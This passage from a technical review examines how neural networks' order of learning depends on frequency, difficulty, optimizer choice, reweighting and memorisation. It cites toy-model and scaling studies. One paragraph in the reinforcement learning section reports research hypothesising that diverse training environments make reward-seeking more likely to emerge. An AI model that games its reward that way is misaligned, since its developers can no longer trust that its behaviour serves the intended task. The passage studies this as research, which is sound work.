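Finding a latent is more informative than failing to find one, especially if changing it alters the model's behaviour. When Templeton and colleagues raised a latent for the Golden Gate Bridge to ten times its normal maximum, Claude 3 Sonnet described itself as the bridge. A good score on a standard SAE test is weaker evidence. Shi and colleagues cite work by Korznikov and colleagues in which SAEs whose directions barely moved from their random starting values scored close to fully trained ones on several such tests.

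To study the order in which the model itself learns features, researchers could train SAEs on successive checkpoints, or on models of different sizes, while keeping the SAE's size and training text the same. If a concept gained a latent only at later checkpoints, that would suggest the model had changed, but not prove that it had just learned the concept, because an existing feature might have grown strong enough for the SAE to find. Researchers could also make a rare concept more frequent in the SAE's training text without changing the model. If a latent then appeared, the model must already have represented the concept, and the latent must have been missing earlier because of the SAE.

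If researchers can name a concept in advance, they can look for it with a linear probe, which avoids the competition for latents. In tests by Chanin and colleagues, no SAE detected first letters as well as a probe did. But a probe can detect information that the model never uses, so researchers need to combine it with an intervention like the one Huang and colleagues made on the comparison task in OLMo. Together, the probe and intervention could link a feature to a known training frequency without an SAE.

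## When something other than frequency sets the order

In most of the experiments so far, frequency varied and everything else stayed roughly equal. The opposite test keeps frequency fixed and changes something else, such as what a skill builds on, how hard it is, or which optimizer trains the network. If the order of learning then changes, frequency alone didn't set it. A weaker claim could still hold, which is that networks first learn whatever is both highly useful and easy to learn, and frequency is one of several factors.

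### Skills built from other skills

The subtasks in multitask sparse parity are unrelated. Michaud, Parker-Sartori and Tegmark (2025), in *On the creation of narrow AI*, linked them in a version called compositional sparse parity. In this version, several control bits can be on at once, and the answer is the parity of all the task bits that the corresponding subtasks use. In the main experiment, four simple subtasks each used a different 4 of the 64 task bits. A fifth, composite subtask had all four control bits on, so its answer was the parity of 16 bits.

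All five subtasks were equally common, but networks learned the simple ones first. Of 40 networks trained on all five, 27 learned the composite subtask within 2 billion examples, typically within 200 million. More surprisingly, none of the 40 networks trained on the composite alone learned it within 2 billion examples, even though they had about five times as many composite examples, since the composite made up all of their data instead of a fifth.

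The reason is that long parities are extremely hard to learn directly. There are about 635,000 ways to choose 4 bits out of 64 but about 490 trillion ways to choose 16, and a network that has found 15 of the 16 correct bits does no better than guessing. A network that already computes the four simple parities only has to combine four values. Michaud, Parker-Sartori and Tegmark suggest that the first hidden layer computes the simple parities and the second combines them. This fits their finding that networks with only one hidden layer learned the composite less often (19 out of 40) and much more slowly.

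The result refutes the simple claim that making a skill more common makes a network learn it sooner. Utility doesn't explain the result either, because the composite's utility also rose fivefold when it became the only task. But the network lost the practice on simple parities that had made the composite learnable. A better rule would therefore also count the frequency of a skill's prerequisites.

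In a smaller experiment, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Physics of Skill Learning*, trained a network to compute three parities on every input, so all three were equally frequent. Two of them used two bits each, and the third used all four of those bits. The network began to make progress on the third only when it had finished the first two. To control for the greater difficulty of a four-bit parity, the researchers replaced the third parity with one on four unrelated bits. The network learned this one much later still, so the first two parities must have helped it learn the original third.

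These experiments separate the effects of dependence and frequency, which the implicit curriculum study could not do for natural skills. It is unknown how often dependence matters this much outside parity tasks. Michaud, Parker-Sartori and Tegmark call their task fairly contrived and point out that self-driving cars don't need to train on a broad collection of text.

### Frequency divided by difficulty

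Minniti, Kulanthaivelu and Sproat (2026), in *Neural Dynamics as the Composition of Quantized Units*, combine frequency and dependence in one formula. Suppose a fraction p of inputs need a skill, each of those inputs moves the network towards the skill by an average amount s per step, and the total distance to cover is d. The other inputs contribute nothing on average. The learning time is then proportional to

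d/(ps) = κ/p

where κ = d/s is the skill's *conditional complexity*. It is conditional because both d and s depend on what the network has already learned. If κ is the same for every skill, the formula reduces to the quantization model's rule that learning time is proportional to 1/p.

Minniti and colleagues tested 64 two-bit parities, which were designed to be equally hard and had frequencies proportional to 1/rank. Even so, frequency predicted the learning order only approximately. In the main run, frequency and learning time had a rank correlation of −0.80, where −1 would mean a perfect frequency order. With other random seeds or another assignment of frequencies to parities, the correlation was between −0.63 and −0.77.

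They then arranged parities in a hierarchy. The answer to a child task combines the parent's answer with a new parity using NAND, which is false only when both inputs are true. The order in which networks learned parents and children depended on how much more common the children were, though we might expect networks to learn parents first.

| Frequency of child relative to parent | Children learned before their parents |
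|---|---|
| 1.1 times | 0 of 96 |
| 2 times | 7 of 96 |
| 5 times | 73 of 96 |

With enough practice, a network can learn the child task without first learning the parent. Learning the parent helps but isn't strictly necessary, whereas the simple parities were practically necessary for learning the 16-bit composite. In a deeper hierarchy of 60 tasks, learning time was proportional to p^(−0.98), and each extra level of depth multiplied it by about 1.14, so five more levels delayed learning about as much as halving the frequency. Dependence only modestly altered the frequency order in that experiment.

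Difficulty can also far outweigh frequency. In another run, each task combined a private part, a single bit, with a three-bit parity that eight tasks shared. The network needed the shared part more often than any one private part. Yet on the task that Minniti and colleagues examined in detail, the private part passed the threshold for learning at step 750 and the shared part at step 12,550. Between those steps, the loss stayed near half a bit, as expected if the network had learned only one of the two parts, because half the time that part settles the answer and half the time it leaves both answers equally likely.

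If researchers infer each skill's difficulty, κ, from how long the skill takes to learn, the formula κ/p will fit any order of learning. In the parity tasks, the number of bits and the depth were known in advance, so the formula could be tested. For a transformer that learned to write out numbers in English, Minniti and colleagues had to estimate difficulty from how many groups of parameters changed as the model learned each unit. Units learned later tended to be rarer and to have a lower ratio of frequency to difficulty, as the theory predicts, but the estimate is only a rough proxy for κ.

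Eric Michaud, who led the work on the quantization model, suggested in 2026 that some often-used mechanisms appear only at large scale because they are hard to learn. If so, a capability that emerges only in the largest models isn't necessarily rare. A possible example is the modular addition task in OLMo, which only the larger models learned even though it was frequent. But that task was invented, and the smaller models might have learned it with longer training.

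### The domino effect

Frequency can also determine the order in which skills are learned without determining how long each one takes. Liu and colleagues trained a network on two unrelated parity tasks, one ten times as frequent as the other. The rarer task took about twice as long to learn, rather than the ten times as long expected if learning time were inversely proportional to frequency. The network made rapid progress on the rarer task only after it had finished learning the common one. Liu and colleagues call this pattern, in which each skill starts to be learned when the one before it is complete, the *domino effect*.

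Their explanation depends on the optimizer. In plain gradient descent, each parameter's step is proportional to its gradient. Sign gradient descent uses only the gradient's sign, so every parameter moves by the same amount, up or down. When a common skill has a much larger gradient than a rare one, it determines the sign for nearly every parameter, and the network hardly moves towards the rare skill. Once the network has learned the common skill, that skill's gradient vanishes. The rare skill then determines the signs and gets full-size steps, however small its gradient is. Adam, the usual optimizer for language models, divides each parameter's step by a running average of its recent gradient sizes. In Liu and colleagues' simulations, its behaviour fell between plain and sign gradient descent.

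They summarise this in a model where skills compete for a fixed amount of learning. Let uᵢ be the part of skill i that the network has yet to learn, starting at 1. Then

duᵢ/dt = −c pᵢuᵢ / (p₁u₁ + p₂u₂ + … + N₀)

where c sets the overall speed and N₀ stands for learning that goes to waste because of noise. Without the denominator, this would be plain gradient descent on squared error. The denominator is the same for every skill, so it changes how fast the network learns but not the path it takes. At every moment, uᵢ = C^(pᵢ) for a single number C that falls from 1 towards 0, which means that the more common skill is always further along.

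The table gives results from this equation for two skills, with no waste, counting a skill as learned when 1 percent of it remains.

| Common skill is more frequent by | Extra time for the rare skill, plain gradient descent | Extra time for the rare skill, competition model | Rare skill learned when the common one is done |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 times | 2 times as long | 1.05 times as long | 90% |
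| 10 times | 10 times as long | 1.5 times as long | 37% |
| 100 times | 100 times as long | 1.9 times as long | 4.5% |
| 1,000 times | 1,000 times as long | 2 times as long | 0.5% |

The domino effect therefore supports the frequency order and contradicts only the quantization model's rule for learning times. When the frequencies are very unequal, the n-th skill is learned after a time proportional to n rather than to 1/pₙ. If pₙ is proportional to n^(−(α+1)), the loss then falls with training steps as a power law with exponent α instead of α/(α+1). For the parity experiment with α = 0.4, the predicted exponent is 0.40 instead of 0.29. Michaud and colleagues measured about 0.45, although using only 500 subtasks also raised their figure.

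Liu and colleagues repeated the parity experiment with four settings of Adam and found that the exponents changed with the settings. The settings that trained best tended to give exponents between the two predictions. They also note that the domino model predicts equal exponents for parameters and training steps. The original Chinchilla fits were 0.34 and 0.28, and a later reanalysis of the same data gave 0.34 and 0.37, so the comparison with real language models doesn't clearly favour either theory.

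The competition disappears if skills don't share parameters. Liu and colleagues minimised a sum of four squared errors with weights of 1, 0.1, 0.01 and 0.001. When each error depended only on its own parameter, sign gradient descent reduced all four at the same pace despite their different weights. When each error depended on a mixture of all four parameters, they fell one after another. With plain gradient descent, the errors fell the same way whether or not they shared parameters.

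Something similar happened in networks trained to square two numbers, one of which was zero 99 percent of the time. Ordinary networks clearly learned to square the other number first, while networks with a separate part for each number did not. In these cases, frequency no longer determines the order of learning. But the researchers knew how to divide the task into skills and gave each skill its own parameters, which nobody knows how to do for language in general.

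### Rare words and Adam

In a language model, individual words come closest to being skills with their own parameters. The first layer has a vector for each token in the vocabulary, and the last layer usually has another set of weights for each possible next token. If frequency interacts with the optimizer as the toy models suggest, the effect should be easy to see in these parameters.

*Heavy-Tailed Class Imbalance and Why Adam Outperforms Gradient Descent on Language Models* (Kunstner, Yadav and colleagues, 2024) found that under gradient descent, the loss on rare words fell much more slowly than the loss on common ones. Since rare words together make up a large part of text, the average loss fell slowly too. Adam and sign-based methods were much less sensitive to word frequency. The paper reproduced the difference in image classifiers and linear models by making some classes far more common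 than others, so the cause isn't specific to language or transformers.

Plain gradient descent does badly because it learns rare words so slowly. If a vocabulary has 50,000 words with frequencies proportional to 1/rank, and learning any word saves the same loss per use, a model has to learn roughly the 16,000 most common words to remove 90 percent of the excess loss. If the time to learn a word is inversely proportional to its frequency, the last of those takes 16,000 times as long as the first. A larger learning rate doesn't solve the problem, because steps big enough for the rare words would make training unstable on the common ones.

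Adam's rescaling narrows the gap in learning time between common and rare words. The first-layer vector for a word gets a gradient only from batches that contain the word. If that happens on a fraction p of steps, with a gradient of size g each time, the average gradient is pg. Adam divides this by the root mean square gradient, √p × g, so the average step is proportional to √p. A word that appears in 10,000 times fewer batches then takes about 100 times as long to learn, instead of 10,000 times. This is a simplification, because Adam's averages cover a limited number of recent steps and a word can be absent for longer than that.

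*Scaling Laws for Gradient Descent and Sign Descent for Linear Bigram Models under Zipf's Law* (Kunstner and Bach, 2025) studies bigram models, which predict each word from the one before it. It shows that with Zipf frequencies, the number of steps gradient descent needs to reach a given small relative error grows almost in proportion to vocabulary size. For sign descent, used as a stand-in for Adam, the number grows only with the square root of vocabulary size. A vocabulary a hundred times larger thus needs nearly a hundred times as many steps with gradient descent and about ten times as many with sign descent. The paper also finds that frequencies proportional to 1/rank, as in real text, are the worst case for gradient descent. If frequencies fall more steeply, a few common words account for most of the loss, and rare words contribute little.

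Changing the optimizer mostly shortens the gaps between when skills are learned without reversing their order, though there may be exceptions. Liu and colleagues compared Adam with two newer optimizers in a simulation where 40 skills competed for 10 dimensions. AdEMAMix, which keeps a long-running average of past gradients, learned the frequent skills better than Adam did but neglected more of the others. Lion learned most skills either completely or not at all, and which ones it learned was partly random, so some frequent skills stayed unlearned while less frequent ones were complete. If trained networks behaved this way, even an order by utility and ease of learning would describe them poorly. But the result comes from a toy model partway through training, and nobody seems to have looked for the same pattern in a language model.

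### Changing how much each example counts

Researchers can also multiply the loss on one kind of input by a weight w. This changes the input's contribution to the expected loss from pℓ to wpℓ, which has the same effect on the average gradient as making the input w times as common. Weighting each kind of input by 1/p cancels the effect of frequency, so any order that remains must come from how much each skill reduces the loss on its inputs and how easy it is to learn.

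Oversampling (showing rare examples more often) produces the same average gradient as upweighting, and neither method adds information about the rare skill. They differ in how they spread the gradient over training. An input with a weight of 100 still appears only occasionally and causes a large update each time, while an input shown 100 times as often causes many small updates, with less time for the network to forget between them. In the spacing experiments of Huang and colleagues, this difference alone could determine whether a network of intermediate width learned a rare task.

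A more drastic choice is to minimise the loss on whichever group of inputs currently has the highest loss. The gradient then comes only from that group, whatever its share of the data. Sagawa, Koh and colleagues (2019) studied this approach in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*. One of their tasks was to tell waterbirds from landbirds in photographs where most waterbirds had water behind them and most landbirds had land. A network that relies on the background can do well on average but fails on the few waterbirds photographed on land.

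They found that training on the worst group made little difference in overparameterised networks, which have enough parameters to fit every training example. When such a network has almost no loss on any training example, giving the worst group more weight has little effect. The network still did badly on new examples from the rare group. Worst-group training helped much more when the researchers combined it with strong regularisation, which stops a network from fitting the training set perfectly.

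This makes sense if the weights matter only while skills compete. The weights affect which skills the network keeps when its capacity is limited, but otherwise they mainly affect which ones it learns first. Once the network has memorised the waterbirds on land, learning a general rule for them does little more to reduce the training loss. Sagawa and colleagues' result doesn't refute the frequency order, but it shows a limit to how far upweighting can make up for a shortage of examples.

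For language models, nobody knows which tokens belong to which rare skill, so Liu and colleagues used the loss as a substitute, reasoning that a model has higher losses on skills it hasn't practised much. They trained GPT-2 small for 10,000 steps and weighted each token by its own loss during the first part of training. Weighting for the first 2,000 steps sped up training the most. Weighting for longer reduced the benefit and could make training slower than with no weighting.

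They suspect that noisy tokens are responsible. Some tokens, such as the digits of a random serial number, are unpredictable however good the model is. Their loss stays high, so the weighting keeps emphasising them. But they have no utility, because there is nothing to learn that would reduce their loss. We can't tell from a high loss alone whether a skill is rare or doesn't exist.

*AlphaZero Neural Scaling and Zipf's Law* (Neumann and Gros, 2024) describes a chess experiment by Ruoss and colleagues (2024) that avoids this problem because a program can evaluate any position. Ruoss and colleagues trained transformers on positions from human games, sampling them either as often as they occurred or with every distinct position equally likely. Training on equally likely positions led to more solved chess puzzles. Puzzles seldom depend on common openings, which no longer took up a large part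 of training. The best training frequencies therefore depend on the test and are not necessarily the natural ones.

### Reinforcement learning

In reinforcement learning, a system learns by acting and receiving rewards, so how often it meets a situation depends on its own behaviour and changes as it learns. Neumann and Gros studied this in AlphaZero, a program that learns board games by playing against itself. Every game starts from the same position and then branches, so early positions recur often and most later ones are rare. The frequencies roughly follow Zipf's law, with an exponent between 0.8 and 1.0.

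Their results for the game Connect Four suggest that frequency matters more than difficulty. AlphaZero's network estimates who will win from a given position, and its error was lowest on the most common positions and rose steadily with frequency rank. Yet a conventional solver took longest on the common positions, because so many possible games follow from them, and the time it needed fell exponentially with rank. This is useful evidence because frequent patterns in language also tend to be simple, which makes the effects of frequency and difficulty hard to separate there. It isn't conclusive, since a position can be hard for a solver and easy for a network. For example, a network that trains on the opening position in every game can store its value without calculating how the game would play out.

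The error rose gradually with rank, instead of jumping at one point as one would expect from the quantization model. Neumann and Gros think this is probably because board positions aren't independent skills. A player needs to know mostly the same things about two positions that differ by one piece.

In Oware and Checkers, larger networks played better up to a certain size and worse beyond it, which researchers call inverse scaling. In both games, players remove pieces until one side has none left, so many different games end in the same few nearly empty boards. Some of these late positions are among the most common in the data. In Oware, almost none of the 100 or so most common positions come from late in the game, but more than 80 percent of the positions ranked below them do.

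Smaller Oware networks predicted the early positions well and the late ones badly, with error jumping by up to a factor of ten where the late positions began. Larger networks did progressively better on the late positions and worse on the early ones. Early positions matter much more for winning, because near the end a simple search can easily find the best move without the network.

This seems to contradict the claimed order across model sizes, since larger networks should add rarer skills without losing common ones. The largest Oware network seems to have learned the early positions and then forgotten them. Across its checkpoints, its error on them fell at first, levelled off and later rose, while its error on late positions kept falling. Neumann and Gros suggest that this may be because the correct value of an early position changes as the players improve, so the network has to keep relearning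 it. The value of a late position hardly changes, because the outcome is almost decided. When a network trains on a fixed collection of text, its targets don't change in this way.

How serious the contradiction is also depends on whether we count positions or skills. If frequencies were exactly proportional to 1/rank for the 100,000 most common positions, the top 100 would account for about 43 percent of visits, and the late positions further down for about 46 percent. If one skill, such as counting the remaining pieces, covers most late positions, that skill could be as common as everything in the opening combined. Neumann and Gros concede that positions are only stand-ins for skills. They also report that removing all late positions from training didn't eliminate the inverse scaling, so these positions can't be the whole cause.

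Reinforcement learning agents may also learn simple policies before complex ones. *Stagewise Reinforcement Learning and the Geometry of the Regret Landscape* (2026) predicts that agents move in stages from simple policies with high regret to complex ones with low regret, where regret is how far an agent's reward falls short of the best possible. An agent in a small grid world did this, and its regret dropped suddenly as its policy became more complex. As with Fourier frequency, this order could hold even if every situation were equally common.

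In reinforcement learning, how often a language model tries a behaviour also matters, because training can reward only what the model does. A useful behaviour that occurs in one attempt in a thousand starts with roughly a thousandth of the reinforcement it would get if the model used it routinely. The model can therefore be slow to learn a skill, even for a common situation, if it rarely produces the right response.

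The number of training environments also matters, because some strategies help in many environments and others in only one. Suppose a model trains for a million episodes, split evenly across 1,000 environments. It can practice a trick that works in a single environment for at most 1,000 episodes, but it can practice a strategy that works everywhere for all million. With ten environments, it could practice each trick for up to 100,000 episodes. Adding environments while keeping the total number of episodes fixed therefore makes general strategies more frequent relative to narrow tricks.

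Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by van der Weij and colleagues, describes a mathematical framework for measuring which training pressures make a trait more common. A toy model in *Physics of RL* examines how the variety of training environments affects reward-seeking, in which a model reasons about what will earn reward and acts accordingly, instead of just doing things that happen to earn it. This strategy can work in many environments, and the toy model leads to the hypothesis that more diverse training makes it more likely to emerge. In the toy model, reward-seeking can start out very improbable and still dominate after training if the environments are diverse enough. The required diversity plotted against the starting probability is nearly a straight line on logarithmic axes.

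If this hypothesis is right, frequency still affects what a model learns, but it has to be counted across environments. The model would learn the general strategy, reward-seeking, because it is useful more often, provided that the model tries it at all. Reward-seeking could be common across the mixture even if no single environment made it common, because its frequency comes from what the environments share. A list of tasks and their frequencies would therefore not be enough to predict what a model will learn.

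## What handles rare disturbances at a given scale

A network still produces an output when an input is too rare for the network to have learned a dedicated mechanism for it. The quality of that output depends largely on what the network learned from other inputs, because a low average loss only weakly limits the loss on any one rare kind of input.

### What a low average loss guarantees

Define the excess loss on a kind of input as the network's loss minus the lowest loss that any predictor could achieve there. Suppose that the average excess over all inputs is at most ε and that the excess is never negative. A class of inputs with probability p and an average excess of e contributes pe to the total. No other input can cancel this contribution, so pe ≤ ε, and

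e ≤ ε/p

If ε is 0.01 nats, the limits are as follows.

| Share of inputs | Largest possible excess loss on the class |
|---|---|
| 10% | 0.1 nats |
| 1% | 1 nat |
| 0.1% | 10 nats |
| 0.01% | 100 nats |

An excess of 0.1 nats lowers the probability of the right token by about a tenth. An excess of 100 nats would divide it by about 10^43, so the limit for the rarest class rules out nothing that could plausibly happen.

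The bound fails if the excess can be negative. If we compare the network with another trained model instead of the best possible predictor, the network may do better than that model on common inputs, and these gains can hide a larger loss on the rare class.

The limit on average excess is tighter for many rare classes together than for any one of them. A thousand classes that each have a probability of 0.01 percent make up 10 percent of all inputs, so their average excess is at most 0.1 nats, and no more than 100 of them can have an excess of 1 nat or more. The network must therefore handle most of them fairly well, but we can't tell from the average which ones it handles badly.

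### Five responses to a rare disturbance

The response to a rare disturbance can come from at least five sources, and more than one may contribute for the same input.

| Response | Conditions that favour it | Expected failure | Test |
|---|---|---|---|
| A default fitted to common cases | Too few examples or too little capacity for anything more specific | The answer to a similar common case, every time | Remove the unusual detail and see whether the output changes |
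| A general mechanism | Many cases that need the same rule, and enough different examples to learn it | Errors on exceptions and on cases the network doesn't recognise | Leave whole kinds of disturbance out of training |
| An overlapping representation | Features that are rarely active together, and enough width for all of them | Errors only in certain contexts | Activate the overlapping features together |
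| Memorised instances | Spare capacity and at least one example | Good results on close matches, poor results elsewhere | Retrain without the example |
| A trace that later updates erase | Long gaps between examples, and low utility for the width | Good results soon after an example, poor ones later | Compare checkpoints just after an example with later ones |

A network needs no examples of a disturbance to respond with a default, the response it learned for common cases. The bird classifiers that Sagawa and colleagues studied could default to "landbird" for a waterbird on land, because most birds on land were landbirds. A default is harmless when the rare case needs the same response as similar common cases, so a correct answer doesn't show that the network detected the disturbance.

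With an overlapping representation, the network responds to the unusual detail, but other features add representational interference. In the theory of Guo and colleagues, the variance of this interference is proportional to the number of other active features and roughly inversely proportional to width. For 10,000 features in 500 dimensions, the standard deviation is about 0.36 when 50 features are active and 0.71 when 200 are, compared with an average feature strength of 1. A rare feature may therefore work when few other features are active and fail when many are, even if they are unrelated to it. In Gorton and Lewis's toy autoencoders, ordinary inputs activated few interfering features, while attacks activated many at once.

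When gradient interference erases what the network learns from each rare example, what a checkpoint shows depends on how recently the network saw one. Suppose a disturbance comes up once every 10,000 steps and the network loses half of what it learned within 100 steps. The network then retains more than half of what it learned for only 1 percent of training, so a checkpoint from a random moment will almost always look as if the network had never learned anything about the disturbance. A memorised instance would remain in the network thousands of steps later.

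### One rule for many rare cases

A thermostat turns the heating on when a room gets too cold, whether someone has opened a window or the weather has changed. It doesn't need information about the cause, so it can handle causes nobody anticipated. A trained network may also handle many different disturbances with one rule, and the relevant frequency for learning that rule is then their combined frequency.

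Suppose a thousand disturbances each occur on one input in a million, and responding correctly to any of them saves 5 nats. A separate skill for one disturbance has a utility of 0.000005 nats. A rule that covers all thousand is used on one input in a thousand, so its utility is 0.005 nats. In the earlier example of the quantization model, with α = 0.5, a skill used on one input in a million ranks about 5,300th, and a skill used on one input in a thousand ranks about 53rd. A network with room for a hundred skills would therefore have the rule but no separate skills for individual disturbances.

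The rule also takes less data to learn. If a skill takes 100 relevant examples to learn, the network needs about 100,000 training examples for the rule and about 100 million for any one special case. A set of 100,000 would include only about 95 of the thousand disturbances. If the rule is general, the network can handle the other 905 even though they were absent from its training data.

A common skill can therefore handle a rare case. In the comparison task that Huang and colleagues inserted into OLMo's training, for example, the 5,000 training pairs were equally common, so the rule for comparing numbers applied 5,000 times as often as any one pair appeared. Larger models also improved on the held-out pairs, which never appeared in training.

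Larger networks may also benefit from retaining individual examples for longer. Huang and colleagues suggest that this lets a network accumulate signals from many batches and learn the structure they share. If so, memorising examples can be a step towards learning a general rule, and a network that forgets each example before the next one appears may never learn it.

Combinations are a common source of rare inputs. If two independent features each occur on one input in 10,000, they occur together on only one in 100 million. A network that can process each feature separately and combine the results can handle the pair without having seen it before.

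*Memorizing Long-tail Data Can Help Generalization Through Composition* (Zhou, Ma and Ge, 2025) tested this with inputs made of three images of handwritten digits, where the answer was the sum of the digits. Some digits were much rarer than others, and 9 was the rarest. Every test input contained at least one 9, mostly in combinations that had never occurred in training. A network that processed each digit separately before combining the results predicted these sums accurately, provided each digit had appeared often enough in training. A network that processed all three images together did much worse. In the first design, every training example helps train the addition step, whatever the digits are. The second design could in principle learn the same method, but its structure doesn't force it to process the digits separately.

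### When pooling fails

The architecture is one reason frequencies may not add up across cases. Another is that the network may have to recognise each case before it can apply the shared rule. A thermostat avoids this problem because every disturbance it handles changes the temperature. If a thousand disturbances have nothing visible in common, the network needs a thousand detectors, each with a use frequency of one in a million, and the shared response is of little use without them. Similarly, in the bilingual models of Gaber and colleagues, practice at recalling a fact in one language hardly helped in the other.

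The rule may also take too much capacity. If a special case needs C parameters and the rule needs R, the rule offers more utility per parameter only if R is less than 1,000C. Even a rule that needs few parameters may be hard for gradient descent to find, like the parity that eight tasks shared in the experiment by Minniti and colleagues. If there are few distinct examples, memorising the answers may be easier than learning the rule.

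Exceptions cause a different kind of failure. Suppose there are two possible responses, and 10 of the thousand disturbances need the opposite one from the rest. A network that guesses evenly has a loss of 0.69 nats on every case. A network that gives the rule's response a probability of 99 percent has a loss of 0.01 nats on the 990 regular cases and 4.6 nats on the 10 exceptions, for an average of about 0.06. Training therefore favours the rule, although it greatly increases the loss on the exceptions. The 10 exceptions together occur on only one input in 100,000, so correcting them may not be worth the capacity.

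To test whether a network has a general mechanism, researchers need to exclude whole kinds of disturbance from training, because the network could handle new examples of familiar kinds by matching them to memorised ones. A network that fails on the excluded kinds might still have the right rule but not detect when it applies. Researchers could check this by giving the network the missing cue directly, or by activating the rule internally, and seeing whether it then responds correctly.

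### Why memorising rare examples can be necessary

Sometimes no rule connects a rare case to the others. Feldman (2019), in *Does Learning Require Memorization?*, argues that a learner may then have to memorise individual examples to get close to the best possible average accuracy, even though some of what it memorises will be useless.

Feldman measures memorisation by how much training on an example changes the model's prediction for that example. If models trained with the example give its label 95 percent of the time, and models trained without it do so 20 percent of the time, the memorisation score is 0.75. An example that the network fits by a general rule has a low score, because the network would have got it right without training on it.

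The argument treats the data as a mixture of many kinds of input, which Feldman calls subpopulations, such as photos of a certain bird species taken from below. Some subpopulations are much more common than others, and the learner doesn't know their frequencies in advance. In a set of n training examples, some will appear exactly once. If such a subpopulation has a frequency of about 1/n, remembering its one example should improve accuracy on similar inputs later. If it is far rarer, the example is an outlier and remembering it gains almost nothing. The learner can't distinguish these cases from a single example, so it can't remember the useful examples without also remembering outliers.

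Feldman's theorem gives the cost of leaving one of these examples unfitted. The expected error rises by at least

τ = E[f²(1 − f)^(n−1)] / E[f(1 − f)^(n−1)]

where f is the frequency of a subpopulation and E is the average over the possible frequencies. The chance of seeing a subpopulation exactly once is proportional to f(1 − f)^(n−1), so τ is the expected frequency of a subpopulation that the learner has seen exactly once.

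For 50,000 subpopulations with a Zipf distribution and 50,000 examples, τ is about 0.47/n, roughly five times the frequency of the rarest subpopulation. About 17 percent of the examples, or 8,500, are the only ones from their subpopulation. Fitting any one of them adds little to accuracy, but a learner that fits none of them has an error rate about 7 percentage points above the best possible. The best possible error rate is about 15 percent if there are ten equally common labels.

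Memorising rare examples is consistent with weighting by frequency, because there are so many rare examples that memorising them lowers average error. But Feldman's learner has no capacity limit. In a small network, memorised examples compete for capacity with everything else the network learns, so an example that would improve accuracy in a larger network may not be worth keeping.

The argument also depends on enough subpopulations having frequencies near 1/n. If hardly any do, almost every example that appears once is an outlier, and ignoring them all barely reduces accuracy. More data can also reduce the need for memorisation. Feldman, Kornowski and Lyu (2025), in *Trade-offs in Data Memorization via Strong Data Processing Inequalities*, prove that for several simple classification problems, an accurate learner with only a few examples must memorise an amount of information proportional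 to the number of input dimensions. The required amount falls as the number of examples grows, at a rate that depends on the problem.

### Removing and suppressing memorised examples

Feldman and Zhang (2020), in *What Neural Networks Memorize and Why*, tested the theory on three labelled image datasets. Retraining a network without each example in turn would have taken far too long, so they trained thousands of networks on random 70 percent subsets of the training data. For each example, they compared the networks whose subsets included it with those whose subsets did not.

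They then looked for pairs in which a memorised training image substantially improved accuracy on a test image with the same label. In CIFAR-100, which has 50,000 training images, they found 1,015 such pairs. Removing the training images in these pairs reduced test accuracy from 76.06 to 73.52 percent. Accuracy on the 888 test images in the pairs fell from 72 to 45 percent, which accounted for nearly all of the overall decline. Of these 888 test images, 774 were paired with only one training image.

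This is what we would expect if memorised examples help only with close matches. Near-duplicates exaggerate the benefit of memorisation but don't fully explain it. The pairs with the strongest influence were almost always near-duplicates or photographs from the same series, which result from how people collected the data. But more than 80 percent of the influences were weaker, and most of those pairs were similar images from different sources.

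Feldman and Zhang also tried a test that needs less compute, keeping a fully trained network and retraining only its last layer on the subsets. They found only 38 memorised training images this way, compared with 18,099 when they retrained the whole network. Most of the memorisation had already happened in earlier layers, so a test that removes an example has to retrain those layers too.

Suppressing memorisation throughout training has had more mixed results. Becker, Konrad and colleagues (2026), in *Random Label Prediction Heads for Studying Memorization in Deep Neural Networks*, gave every training image an extra, random label. They trained a small added output to predict this label from the network's internal features, which is possible only if the features identify individual images. They penalised the main network whenever the prediction was correct.

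The penalty raised test accuracy on the full ImageNet collection by 1.5 percentage points, to 68.5 percent, but lowered it on CIFAR-100. It also didn't help on small subsets of ImageNet, even though networks memorised more of those. Becker and colleagues suggest that when examples are plentiful, preventing memorisation makes the network use features that characterise a class, but when examples are scarce, the features that a few images share may be accidental. On a version of ImageNet with very unequal class sizes, the network trained with the penalty could no longer correctly predict the classes with few training images.

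The result for rare classes supports Feldman's theory. The gain on full ImageNet is weaker evidence against it than it seems, because the penalty on the last layer moved some memorisation into earlier layers. When Becker and colleagues penalised every layer, memorisation fell throughout the network but test accuracy no longer improved. A method that raises average accuracy can harm rare classes, so its effect on them has to be measured separately.

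A memorised example can also help with inputs that don't closely resemble it, if the network can combine it with something else. Zhou and colleagues added handwritten characters to their digit task, each kind appearing exactly once in training. Networks correctly handled test inputs with two of these characters only if they had memorised the training data and their architecture could combine the parts. Networks that lacked either did significantly worse.

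Their linear theory explains how one example can be enough to learn a feature. Suppose the correct output is the sum of the contributions of the features present. If a training example contains one unfamiliar feature, the learner can subtract the known contributions from the label, leaving the unfamiliar feature's contribution plus any label noise. If that noise has variance σ², the expected squared error on a new input with t features learned this way is at most σ²t. The method fails if two unfamiliar features occur only together, because the learner can then find only the sum of their contributions.

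### What a successful regulator has to model

Some arguments that a successful regulator must model its environment assume good performance in every situation. In *What Must Generalist Agents Remember?*, Yamin, Deka and colleagues (2026) consider an agent that isn't told which of several environments it is in. Two environments may look the same at some point but require different actions there. If the agent performs nearly optimally in both, its memory at that point must usually differ between them.

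Suppose a wrong action at that point loses the agent 1 unit of reward, the agent always gets there, and later rewards count as much as earlier ones. If the agent loses at most 0.01 in every environment, Yamin and colleagues' result implies that the distributions of its memory in the two environments differ by at least 0.98, on a scale from 0 (identical) to 1 (no overlap).

An average guarantee is much weaker. If the average loss is at most 0.01 and the rarer environment has probability p, the loss there can be as high as 0.01/p. The same reasoning then gives a minimum difference of

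1 − 0.01/p − 0.01/(1 − p)

The guarantee is about 0.89 if p is 10 percent, but there is none if p is 1 percent. In that case, an agent that always acts as if it were in the common environment has an average loss of exactly 0.01 without distinguishing the two environments. Unlike ordinary training, worst-group training aims for the stronger guarantee.

Nayebi starts from average performance, and the limit for each group of tests is also inversely proportional to the group's probability. For tests in which the better of two bets wins at least 75 percent of the time, the probability that the agent's memory confuses situations that call for opposite bets is at most three times the average regret, divided by the group's share of all tests. If the average regret is 0.01, the limit is 30 percent for a group that makes up a tenth of the tests. For any group below 3 percent, the limit exceeds 100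 percent and therefore rules nothing out.

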